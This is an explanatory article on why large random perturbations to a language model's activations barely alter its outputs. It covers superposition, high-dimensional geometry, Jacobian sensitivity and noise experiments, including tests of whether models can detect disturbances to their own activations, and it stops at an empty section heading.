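# Why large random changes to a language model's activations barely alter its behaviour, and what this shows about how transformers represent information

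## What activations are and what it means to perturb them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. At each stage of the computation, the intermediate result for each word is a long list of numbers called an activation. Anyone who runs an open model can read and overwrite these numbers during the computation, so researchers often study models by changing an activation and comparing the output before and after. In many of these experiments, a large change in a random direction often leaves the output nearly the same, while a change of the same size in a chosen direction can switch the topic of the text or even its language.

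In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) compared a chosen direction with a random one in Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. At layer 18, Srivastav added a vector along the direction that best separates English activations from Chinese ones. English prompts then produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese. A random vector of the same length, added at the same layer, left the Chinese share at 2.7%. In the reverse test, which used Chinese prompts, the chosen direction cut the Chinese share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random one cut it only to 86.6%.

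Adding a vector to a model's activations can also change the topic or style of its output. In *Activation Addition* (2023), a model continued the words "I went up to my friend and said" with an apology for not being able to help. With a "weddings" vector added, it talked about an episode of a wedding show instead. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for explaining things by analogy raised the measured score of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-IT from about 3.22 to 3.94. Random vectors of the same length left the score at 3.22.

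However, each of these scores measures only one property of the text. The share of Chinese characters can stay at 2.7% while the meaning of the English sentences changes. Srivastav also found random pushes that made some larger Qwen models drift from Chinese toward English. To say what "barely alters" means, we need to look at what a model computes between its input and its output.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

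A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. It first converts each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Here, an activation means the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer.

A layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, contains two blocks. The attention block carries information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") treats each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Barez,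 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the two steps as sums. If h is the activation that enters the layer, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ enters the next layer. The activation at any depth is therefore the initial vector plus the outputs of all the blocks up to that point. This has a consequence for anyone who interferes. A vector added at layer 5 is still part of the sum at layer 20, unless some block in between adds a vector that cancels it.

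The formulas leave out a step in which most current models normalise the activation before each block, rescaling its numbers to a standard size. One common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries; another, LayerNorm, subtracts their mean and then divides by their standard deviation. If an activation doubles in length but keeps its direction, the next block receives the same input as before. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that the computation depends far more on the activation's direction than on its length. Length still matters, because the block adds its output to the vector from before rescaling, and the same output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

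Activations from different inputs have nearly the same length at a given layer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) therefore treats them as points on a sphere and restores the original length after each intervention, so that only the direction changes.

### Features as directions

Directions in the space of activations are usually interpreted as features, which are properties of the text that the model represents and uses, such as being in Chinese or having an angry tone. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction. Projecting an activation onto that direction (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing) should then measure how strongly the feature is present, and adding more of the direction should shift the model's behaviour accordingly. An activation would be approximately a sum of feature directions,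 each multiplied by its strength.

Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that fails in some cases. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), for example, argues that some features need several dimensions and do not split into independent single directions.

A space of 2,048 dimensions can contain at most 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to keep track of many more properties than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed how small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features lie along directions that, in a large space, can be nearly but not exactly at right angles. Because these directions overlap, one feature produces a spurious signal when another is read, which is called interference.

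Two dimensions are enough to show the principle, although the overlaps are much larger than in a space with many dimensions. Suppose features A, B and C are arrows of length 1 drawn from the centre of a page, 120 degrees apart. If only A is present, the activation is arrow A. Its projection onto A is 1, which is correct, and its projections onto B and C are −0.5 each, which is interference. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero, such as ReLU, removes both errors. If A and B are present together, their arrows add up to a vector that points directly away from C, and its projections onto A and B are 0.5 each when they should be 1. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every projection is 0. The scheme therefore works only if features seldom occur together. Consistent with this, the small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* began to use superposition as their features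 became sparser.

Adding a vector p to the activations changes the reading of each feature by the projection of p onto that feature's direction. If p is chosen to point along one feature's direction, that feature's reading changes by the full length of p. A random p in thousands of dimensions changes each reading by only a small fraction of its length. A mechanism that removes small errors might remove these changes too, but whether large models contain one is a separate question. Even superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues point out. Individual neurons in these models often respond to unrelated concepts, which superposition would explain, but other causes can produce the same pattern.

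Two techniques supply the chosen directions in most experiments. One is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions. Each entry is only a candidate feature direction, since some may play no part in the language model's computation.

The other technique starts from a concept the researcher has picked. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used a language model to help write at least 30 pairs of prompts for each concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then averaged the differences in activations within each pair to get a contrastive direction. Steering means adding a direction, found this way or by another method, to change what the model writes.

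### The basic experiment

A perturbation experiment compares two runs of a model on the same text. Stefan Heimersheim used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model whose activations each have 768 numbers, in a 2024 interim report on activation plateaus. In the first run, the model processes ten tokens of web text while the experimenter records the activations and the output. In the second run, the experimenter pauses the computation at an early layer, replaces the last token's activation with an altered copy, lets the remaining layers run, and measures how much the output differs from that of the first run. Repeating the second run with increasingly large alterations gives a curve of output change against perturbation size.

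There are two ways to make the altered copy. The simpler one adds a vector, which in general changes both the length and the direction of the activation. The other rotates the activation toward a given direction and keeps its length fixed. Let a be the original activation, ‖a‖ its length, and u a vector of length 1 at right angles to a. A rotation by the angle θ gives

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

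At θ = 0 this is the original activation, at 90 degrees nothing of the original is left, and at 180 degrees the activation points the opposite way. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use rotation throughout because it separates the effect of direction from the effect of length. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) follow the activation around the full circle and examine how the later layers distort it.

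An isotropic random direction is equally likely to have any orientation. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so an isotropic push goes mostly in directions where the model's own activations hardly differ. A covariance-matched random direction varies most where real activations vary most. In Heimersheim's runs, GPT-2 was much less sensitive to isotropic directions, and Heimersheim rejected them as a baseline. Srivastav's language experiment used isotropic random vectors, so part of the large gap between 99.4% and 2.7% may be due to the random vector being unlike real variation. The gap alone does not show that language has a specially protected direction.

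Experiments also differ in how often they intervene. Heimersheim altered the activation at one token in one layer. In the main tests, Srivastav perturbed the activation at the last prompt token and then at every generated token, always in a single layer. Other studies add fresh noise at every layer, so new errors enter before the old ones have gone.

### Three places to look for a change

The most obvious way to compare the two runs is by the texts or answers they produce, but this is a coarse measure. If a model always writes its most probable token, its choice changes only when another token becomes more probable. But once one token differs, everything after it may differ too.

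The next-token probabilities can show smaller effects, and the standard measure of the change in them is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is the sum, over all tokens, of the original probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the new one. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If a perturbation changes one token's probability from 0.99 to 0.55 and a second token's from 0.01 to 0.45, the KL divergence is about 0.54, using natural logarithms. In one of the GPT-2 tests, Heimersheim took 0.5 as the point where a perturbation had produced a definite change. But the first token is still more probable than the second, so a model that always picks the most probable token would produce the same output.

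A third comparison measures the L2 distance between the two runs' activations at a late layer, which is the length of the difference between them. This distance can be positive even when the output barely changes. GPT-2, for instance, normalises the last activation before turning it into probabilities, so changing only that activation's length would give a positive L2 distance but a KL divergence of practically zero.

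The same disturbance to a model's activations can barely affect its answers to one question but strongly affect its answers to another. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models prompts that contained two sentences. While a model processed one of the sentences, they disturbed the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks in every layer, either by adding random noise or by setting random entries to zero. Then they asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. Up to a certain strength of disturbance, every model answered at least 95% of these questions correctly. When they asked which sentence had been disturbed, all the models reached about 80% accuracy or more at suitable strengths, and most reached 100%. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B identified the disturbed sentence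 perfectly even at strengths that barely affected their answers to the easy questions. The later layers had evidently not erased the disturbance, and it affected the output when a question depended on it.

### When is the claim true?

The claim is that large random changes to a model's activations barely alter its behaviour. Whether this is true depends on which of the three kinds of behaviour just described we mean, and on the layer, the direction of the change, and the unit we use to measure its size.

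Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb activations early in the network and measure the effect late, because resistance to small perturbations is more pronounced when more layers lie in between. A late perturbation leaves fewer layers to counteract it. When Srivastav applied large perturbations along the language direction in the last quarter of the network, the text typically began to break down, often into repetition. That direction was not random, so the result does not establish how random perturbations behave at the same depth.

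The direction of the perturbation makes an even larger difference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, varied by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions.

A perturbation's raw size is of little use by itself. In the experiments of Fornasiere and colleagues, the strongest noise that left the easy answers at least 95% correct had a standard deviation of 0.004 in Mistral-Small-24B and 0.27 in Seed-OSS-36B. That does not make Seed-OSS-36B nearly seventy times as robust, because activations can be much larger in one model than in another.

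## How big a random perturbation is: a calculation in 4,096 dimensions

To compare perturbations across models, we have to measure them relative to the activations. We can express a perturbation's size as a fraction of the activation's norm, as the angle by which it turns the activation, or as a number of standard deviations. In thousands of dimensions, the same perturbation can look tiny in one of these units and enormous in another. The example below uses d = 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B.

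### Standard deviations, lengths and angles

Suppose we record many activations at one layer and subtract their mean. Suppose also that the centred activations all have norm N and vary equally in all directions. The variances along the 4,096 coordinate axes add up to N², so the variance along any direction is N²/4,096 and the standard deviation is N/64.

A push of five standard deviations along a single random direction is only about 8% as long as the activation (5N/64, where N is the activation's norm), even though a normally distributed quantity strays five standard deviations from its mean less than once in a million draws. The push is almost at right angles to the activation, so it turns the activation by about 4.5 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 5/64.

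Noise of one standard deviation in every coordinate is a much larger perturbation, although it sounds milder. Its squared length is about 4,096 × (N/64)² = N², so the noise is about as long as the activation, whose length is N. Adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees and lengthens it to about 1.41N. These figures hold for practically every draw, because the noise's length varies by only about 1%. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes this concentration of lengths around one value as a general property of random vectors in high dimensions.

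Fornasiere and colleagues give their noise as a standard deviation per coordinate, which we multiply by √d to get the length of the noise vector. In 4,096 dimensions, a standard deviation of 0.27 gives a length of about 17. Their other method, dropout, sets each entry of the activation vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. At p = 0.5, about half the entries become zero and the others double, which turns the activation vector by about 45 degrees.

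We can also compare a perturbation's size with the distance between two real activations, which Heimersheim puts at about 50 in GPT-2 small. In our example this distance is typically 1.41N. The push of five standard deviations is less than 6% of that distance, and the noise in every coordinate is about 71% of it.

### How much a random push changes each feature

The angles above depend on the push being almost at right angles to the activation. To see why it is, suppose u is a random vector of length 1 and f is any fixed vector of length 1. We can rotate the coordinates so that f lies along the first axis. The inner product of u and f is then the first entry of u. The squares of u's 4,096 entries add up to 1, and the entries all have the same distribution, so each entry has a mean square of 1/4,096 and a typical size of 1/64.

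*On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) gives the distribution of the angle between a random direction and f, a result that goes back to the mathematician Émile Borel. If the angle's deviation from 90 degrees is measured in radians and multiplied by √n, where n is the number of dimensions, its distribution approaches a standard normal as n grows. In 4,096 dimensions, the angle therefore has a standard deviation of about 1/64 of a radian, or 0.9 degrees, and 99% of random directions lie within about 2.3 degrees of a right angle to f.

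Since f can be any direction, including a feature's, a random push of length r changes the reading of a given feature by only about r/64.

If the model has a million features, a few will lie closer to the push than most. The largest of m overlaps is about √(2 ln(m)/d), or 8% for a million features and only 10% for a billion. By the same estimate, the closest two of a million random directions in this space are about 83 degrees apart. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) worked out how such extreme angles behave among many random vectors in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*.

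Whether an overlap of 8% matters depends on how strong a feature is when present. Suppose 50 features are active, with equal strength and nearly at right angles to one another. Their squared strengths add up to N², so each has strength N/√50, or about 0.14N. The table compares the two pushes with that strength.

| | Five standard deviations along one random direction | One standard deviation in every coordinate |
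|---|---|---|
| Length of the push | 0.08N | N |
| Turn of the activation | 4.5° | 45° |
| Change in a typical feature, as a share of an active feature's strength | 0.9% | 11% |
| Change in the most affected of a million features | 4.5% | 58% |

The smaller random push has a negligible effect on every feature, but a push of the same size aimed along one feature would change that feature's reading by 55% of an active feature's strength. The larger random push turns the activation by 45 degrees, yet each of the 50 active features' readings stays within roughly 11% of its original value.

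Superposition causes interference in the inactive features even without a push. If the million features point in random directions, the 50 active ones together give each inactive feature a spurious reading of about N/64. The larger push adds a second random reading of about the same size. This raises the number of inactive features that read above half the strength of an active one from about three to about 700. However, most current models rescale the activation before each block. Shrinking it from 1.41N back to N reduces the number to about three again, while the active features still read at about 71% of their original strength. A block that ignored all readings below half the original strength would therefore work almost as before.

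This calculation assumes equally strong, randomly oriented features and a convenient threshold. Heimersheim gave a similar explanation for the robustness of GPT-2 small, in which about 100 of some 20,000 features are active and a random perturbation adds a little noise to many features. But when Heimersheim fed random directions into a sparse autoencoder, the number of active features ranged from 10 to 20,000, with a peak around 30. This wide range does not fit weak noise spread evenly across features, although Heimersheim was unsure that the autoencoder's encoder was the right tool for the test.

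### Why a random push leaves the usual activations behind

Equal variance describes all the activations together. A single activation in our example is still a sum of only 50 features, which greatly restricts where it can lie. Heimersheim has called such an activation space "spiky". With eight features in three dimensions, all activations lie on eight lines through the origin if one feature is active at a time, and on planes if two are. In our example they lie on 50-dimensional flat pieces, one for each combination of 50 features.

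On average, only 50/4,096 of a random perturbation's squared length, about 1.2%, lies within the piece where the activation started. Almost all of the perturbation leads to places that the model did not encounter in training. Matching the perturbation to the activations' covariance does not change this, because every direction in our example has the same variance, so a covariance-matched direction is also isotropic.

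Heimersheim finds the robustness of language models more puzzling given this picture, because training didn't directly require them to behave sensibly at points far outside the usual region. The calculation with 50 features offers a partial explanation. If later layers respond only to the readings of individual features, such a point can still affect them in much the same way as an ordinary activation with weak noise.

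The picture may also be too simple. It predicts that a linear probe, which measures a single feature, should give little more than noise when that feature is absent. Heimersheim notes that in practice probes give noticeable readings for most tokens. Heimersheim also expects the number of active features to vary, for instance between 80 and 120, which would make the edges of the pieces less sharp.

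### When activations vary more in some directions than in others

Real activations do not vary equally in all directions. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured how unequal they are in six models, using the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

Here λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, which are perpendicular axes ordered from most to least variance. The ratio is d if all directions have equal variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. It was 1.4 at the final layer of GPT-2 small, where two directions held 90% of the variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, it was 1.02 at the middle layer and 19 at the final layer. In Pythia-70m, a small open model with 512 dimensions, it was between 41 and 113 at every layer.

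If one dominant direction instead holds 90% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the standard deviation is 0.95N along the dominant direction and N/202 along each of the others. A push of five standard deviations is then almost five times the norm along the dominant direction and 2.5% of the norm along any other. Noise of N/64 in every coordinate, which was one standard deviation before, is now more than three standard deviations in every direction except the dominant one.

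Measuring the standard deviation along the random direction itself does not solve the problem. Its mean square is still N²/4,096, but most of that comes from the random direction's slight overlap with the dominant one. The result is therefore a poor measure of how much activations vary along the thousands of other directions in which the perturbation also moves them.

Unequal variance also makes covariance-matched directions less close to orthogonal. The typical overlap between two of them is about one over the square root of the participation ratio, rather than one over the square root of d. With a ratio of 19, the overlap is about 0.23, or an angle of 77 degrees. With a ratio near 1, most covariance-matched directions lie close to the same line, so an experiment that draws ten of them may in effect test only one direction.

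Some models also have outlier coordinates, single entries of the activation that are far larger than the others. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found entries of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were around 30 to 40. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), these massive activations start in one layer, where the normalisation and the weights of the MLP block produce them. The residual stream carries them through the later layers.

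A single very large entry can make a percentage of the norm almost meaningless. Suppose one entry is 8,000 and the other 4,095 are around 1, and those 4,095 together have a length of 64. A random push of 8% of the norm has a length of about 625. It turns the whole activation by 4.5 degrees, as before, but it turns the other 4,095 entries, taken together, by about 84 degrees. If those entries contain most of what later layers use, the push has replaced nearly all of that information. Subtracting the mean activation across tokens removes an outlier that is nearly the same for every token, but experimenters who quote a share of the full norm leave it in.

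Uneven variance also makes isotropic directions a poor baseline, a problem that *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2* points out in two earlier studies. For a fairer baseline, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pair activations at random and average the differences within 30 pairs. The resulting direction reflects the uneven variance of real activations but does not correspond to a concept shared across the pairs.

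The evidence is mixed on whether high-variance directions affect the model more than random ones. Quemy perturbed the final activations of GPT-2 small, just before the model turns them into probabilities, with vectors 5% as long as a typical activation. The KL divergence averaged 0.12 along the eight directions with the highest variance, 0.56 along eight random directions, and 6.0 along the eight directions to which the probabilities are most sensitive. But in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that high-variance directions had a larger effect than random ones in four open models. They estimated the effect on the final-layer activations of later tokens, so their perturbations, unlike Quemy's, still had layers to pass through. Heimersheim's early-layer tests on GPT-2 small, in which isotropic directions had unusually little effect, are consistent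 with this.

### The effect of a random push if the model were linear

The calculation with 50 features relied on superposition and a threshold. A more general argument needs neither. For a small enough push δ, the change in any output F of the model is approximately linear:

F(a + δ) − F(a) ≈ Jδ

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each number in the output changes as each number in the activation changes. The output can be a late-layer activation, for example.

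Any such matrix has d perpendicular input directions that it stretches by factors s₁, s₂, …, s_d, called its singular values. If δ points in a random direction, its squared component along each of them averages ‖δ‖²/d. Adding up the stretched components gives

average of ‖Jδ‖² = (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_d²) · ‖δ‖²/d = ‖J‖_F² · ‖δ‖²/d

where ‖J‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries in J.

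Suppose only 100 of the 4,096 directions affect the output, and J stretches each of them by the same factor s. A push δ along one of them changes the output by s‖δ‖. A random push of the same length changes it by about √(100/4,096) times as much, or 16%, so it would have to be 6.4 times as long to have an effect of the same size. The size of the effect varies by only about 7% between random pushes, because each push averages over 100 directions.

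The 100 directions could be 100 features at right angles to one another, with no superposition. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) derived the same effect for linear classifiers. In d dimensions, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision to have the same effect. If an attacker can choose the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m). In 4,096 dimensions, the factor is 64 for a single random direction and about 10 for a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions.

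In a comment on Heimersheim's interim report, a reader named Lawrence objected that the GPT-2 results did not support superposition, because a model that reads information along particular directions and behaves correctly on similar inputs should respond weakly to random pushes anyway. Heimersheim agreed about superposition, but replied that saying the model behaves correctly describes the robustness without explaining how the layers achieve it.

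The effect of a random push depends on how many directions a model is sensitive to. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the Jacobian of each layer in three open models and multiplied each model's Jacobians together. They summarised the product by its effective rank, which equals k if k directions matter equally and the rest do not matter at all. From the first layer to the last, the effective rank was about 7 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 42 in OLMo 3 7B, both of which have 4,096 dimensions. By the formula above, a random push would have at most 4% of the effect of a push in the most sensitive direction in Llama, and at most 10% in OLMo. Before training, OLMo's effective rank was about 326, which gives a limit of 28%, so training concentrated the model's sensitivity in fewer directions. These figures leave out the effects of attention between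 tokens, because Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token through the layers on its own.

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) gives a very different effective rank, about 1,990 for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, or 86% of its 2,304 dimensions. This is a rough estimate, extrapolated from counts of influential features in sparse autoencoders of increasing size. Its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and the upper end is more than the layer's number of dimensions. The estimate also covers many texts at once, so a direction can count even if it matters for only some of them.

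The number may be much smaller for a single activation, which is what a perturbation experiment tests. In Quemy's tests on the final activations of GPT-2 small, 34% of predictions survived when the activation was compressed to eight numbers, while 39% needed more than 128. Ostrow and colleagues show that an average over many Jacobians can look unlike any one of them, so predicting a perturbation's effect on a particular prompt requires the Jacobian for that prompt.

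### Flat curves and the quadratic start of KL divergence

The linear account can explain why random pushes have little effect, but not why the output would barely change at first and then jump. If the change in the output is Jδ, doubling δ doubles the change. A plot of the output's L2 distance against the size of the push is then a straight line from zero, steep for sensitive directions and shallow for random ones. Rotating the activation instead of adding a vector makes little difference, because the distance the activation moves is nearly proportional to the angle up to 45 degrees and beyond. Heimersheim's curves for GPT-2 small stay low at first and then climb, so the sensitivity must change as the push grows. Error correction by later layers is one possible cause.

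Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that, under superposition, a linear response cannot be more sensitive to each feature than to the mixtures between features. The squared effect ‖Jδ‖² has at most d independent axes of sensitivity, and there are many more than d features.

The shape of a curve is harder to interpret when it shows KL divergence. Let p be the original probability of a token and p + ε its new probability. Expanding the logarithm for small changes gives

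KL = −Σ p · ln(1 + ε/p) ≈ −Σ ε + ½ Σ ε²/p

where each sum runs over all tokens. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the changes ε add up to zero and the first term vanishes. What remains is quadratic. If the probabilities change in proportion to the push, the KL divergence grows with the square of its size.

If two tokens each have probability 0.5, moving 0.01 of probability from one to the other gives a KL divergence of 0.0002. Moving 0.1 gives 0.02, which is a hundred times as large. If a purely quadratic curve reaches 0.5 at some perturbation size, it is at 0.03 at a quarter of that size and 0.005 at a tenth, which looks like zero on an ordinary plot. A flat start on a KL plot is therefore not by itself evidence of a plateau.

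Dividing the KL divergence by the squared size of the push doesn't always solve this. It would turn a quadratic curve into a constant, but the conversion to probabilities can bend the curve further. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, raising the second token's logit by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.007. Raising it by 5 gives 0.86, about 122 times as much, where a quadratic curve would give 25 times as much. The curve therefore still looks like a plateau with an edge, even though the logit rises in a straight line.

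The L2 distance between late-layer activations avoids both problems, because it grows linearly with small perturbations and is measured before the conversion to probabilities. If that distance also stays near zero and then rises steeply as the perturbation grows, the layers in between are responding nonlinearly.

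## Adding noise to hidden states: when answers stay correct and when they fail

In several experiments, researchers judge a perturbation by the text or answers a model produces. They often call activations "hidden states".

### A random vector in GPT-2-XL

An early test of this kind, from 2023, used GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each activation. The experimenters had made a steering vector for anger by subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger". To test whether any vector of that size would change the text, they scaled a random vector to the same norm and added it before layer 20 while the model continued the prompt "I think you're".

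The random vector was roughly as long as the activations it changed, yet the model still produced much the same kind of text. In the published sample, the model wrote text agreeing with someone and then admitting to not knowing how to proceed, with or without the random vector. A random vector ten times as long changed the content (the model began to use female pronouns for the film character Shrek), but the text remained about as coherent as before.

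The experimenters changed the activations of only two tokens near the start of the prompt, so the model processed the rest of the prompt and its own output without further interference. Over dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, as measured by KL divergence. The anger vector's effect was still more visible, presumably because it shifted probability toward angry words in particular.

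Large random vectors can also change the text visibly. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, and between 40% and 72% of them passed the filter for a visible effect. Of the random directions that passed, 69% to 85% had no consistent effect across the tests, compared with 21% to 26% of the directions from sparse autoencoders.

### How much noise easy answers survive

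Fornasiere and colleagues measured how much disturbance a model can tolerate, which samples of text do not show. They used the easy questions described earlier and tested models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed the activations at every token of one of the two sentences and took the most probable next token as the answer. All the models answered perfectly when the disturbance was weak and began to make mistakes beyond some strength.

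In a second test, the researchers asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Each range in the table starts at the highest disturbance strength at which the model still could not identify the sentence. It ends at the highest strength at which the model still answered at least 95% of the easy questions correctly. The last column is calculated from the upper dropout limit, as explained below.

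| Model | Dropout rate | Standard deviation of noise | Change in a block's output at the upper dropout limit, relative to its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.14–0.68 | 0.006–0.014 | 1.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.06–0.46 | 0.003–0.010 | 0.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.10–0.52 | 0.001–0.004 | 1.0 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.26–0.66 | 0.02–0.08 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10–0.46 | 0.05–0.10 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18–0.54 | 0.10–0.22 | 1.1 |
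| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.012–0.52 | 0.009–0.04 | 1.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.36–0.86 | 0.14–0.27 | 2.5 |

The noise limits cannot be compared across models without the norm (length) of each model's activations, which Fornasiere and colleagues do not report. Norms vary widely, and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found them to be 4.8 to 20.1 times as large in GPT-J and Pythia as in a Llama model. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used a steering push with a norm of 60 in a Qwen model and 2 in a Llama model. Both pushes were the same fraction of the model's activation norm, and they had the same kind of effect.

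Another study, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), found a median activation norm of about 2.46 after Llama3.1-8B's third layer, which allows a rough estimate of the noise's relative size. At the upper limit of 0.010, each noise vector has a length of 0.010 × √4,096 = 0.64, or 26% of that norm. The noise experiment adds two such vectors per layer, so six by the end of the third layer. Independent random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the six together have a length of about 0.64 × √6 = 1.6, or 64% of the norm. This estimate ignores how the blocks respond to the noise. Activations also grow with depth, so the same noise is a smaller share of them in later layers.

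Dropout needs no such conversion, because it changes each entry in proportion to the entry's size. At rate p, an entry x changes by −x with probability p and otherwise by x · p/(1 − p). The mean square of the change is x² · p/(1 − p), so the vector changes by about √(p/(1 − p)) times its length. This ratio, given in the last column of the table, ranges only from 0.9 to 2.5, while the noise limits differ by a factor of nearly 70. Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3-32B tolerate almost the same dropout rate, but the noise limit is 55 times as high in Qwen3-32B. Most of the spread in the noise limits therefore probably comes from the scale of the activations rather than differences in robustness.

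Even the two models with the lowest dropout limit, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, still answered correctly when dropout rotated the output of every block by about 43 degrees. But the noise affected only one of the two sentences and not the question, so a model could still find the right answer by elimination using only the undisturbed sentence. The limits are therefore specific to this task, and models might tolerate less noise on a task that depends on every word of the disturbed sentence.

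Models still differ in how much noise they tolerate when the noise is set as a share of the activation norm. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) scaled noise this way and found that the StarCoder and Pythia families, whose activations have large norms, were less robust than others. The paper attributes this to the larger absolute noise. Outlier entries are another possible cause, because they can make a share of the norm misleading.

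### Noise that leaves answers intact but does not go unnoticed

Fornasiere and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for how the models could identify the disturbed sentence and still answer the easy questions. If noise drew a model toward the disturbed sentence whatever the question, a model that always located the disturbance would get only about half of the easy questions right, because the disturbed sentence was the correct answer in about half of them. It got at least 95% right. Another possible explanation is that the models identify the disturbed sentence because they give it a lower probability. However, the two sentences in the location test were identical, and most models gave a disturbed copy a higher probability than the same copy undisturbed.

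In a different test, the models saw a single sentence and had to say whether anyone had perturbed it. A "yes" is hard to interpret here, because a perturbation can also push a model toward "yes" on unrelated questions. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that adding a concept's direction to the activations pushed a model toward "yes" as strongly on factual questions whose answer was "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, as on questions about the intervention. Fornasiere and colleagues ran similar controls. Without a perturbation, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the upper limits in the table, most models did so at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. On questions with a clear "no" answer, such as whether an English sentence was in French, no model wrongly answered "yes" more than 17.1% of the time.

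Some models could also distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Given the labels "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B identified noise correctly in up to 86.7% of cases. Most of the other models needed labelled examples in the prompt, and Llama3.1-8B stayed near chance even with them.

### When the ability appears during training

Olmo's developers have published versions of the model from many stages of training, so Fornasiere and colleagues could track how its ability to locate disturbances developed. For most of the first and main stage of pretraining, Olmo3.1-32B located disturbances no better than chance, although it learned to answer the easy questions much earlier. Its accuracy at locating disturbances rose near the end of that stage. The released base model, after two more pretraining stages, was above chance, and every later version exceeded 95%.

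On the yes-or-no test, by contrast, the base model answered at chance, with or without a disturbance. After training on example conversations, it answered "yes" more often as the disturbance grew. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO) then made it say "yes" less often, even to questions that had no correct answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. The model had become more reluctant to say "yes" when uncertain, not less sensitive to disturbances. A "no" is therefore weak evidence that the disturbance had no detectable effect on the model.

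Rubin and colleagues looked for this trace directly. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences and added a vector to every token of one of them. They then used a linear classifier to identify that sentence from the activation at the prompt's last token, which they had not altered. Half of the vectors pointed in random directions and half along concepts, and all were four times as long as a typical activation. When the model had been trained on only 8.4 billion tokens, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). In the released base model, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

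Even in untrained networks with random weights, a classifier could locate random pushes eight times as long as a typical activation with 31.5% accuracy, well above chance. In a separate check, Rubin and colleagues blocked attention to the altered sentence after the push, and the difference at later tokens vanished completely, which showed that attention had carried the trace from one token to another. These results make the models' ability to locate noise weaker evidence of self-knowledge, but they also count against the idea that later layers simply remove a random push.

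### Random pushes that models fail to report

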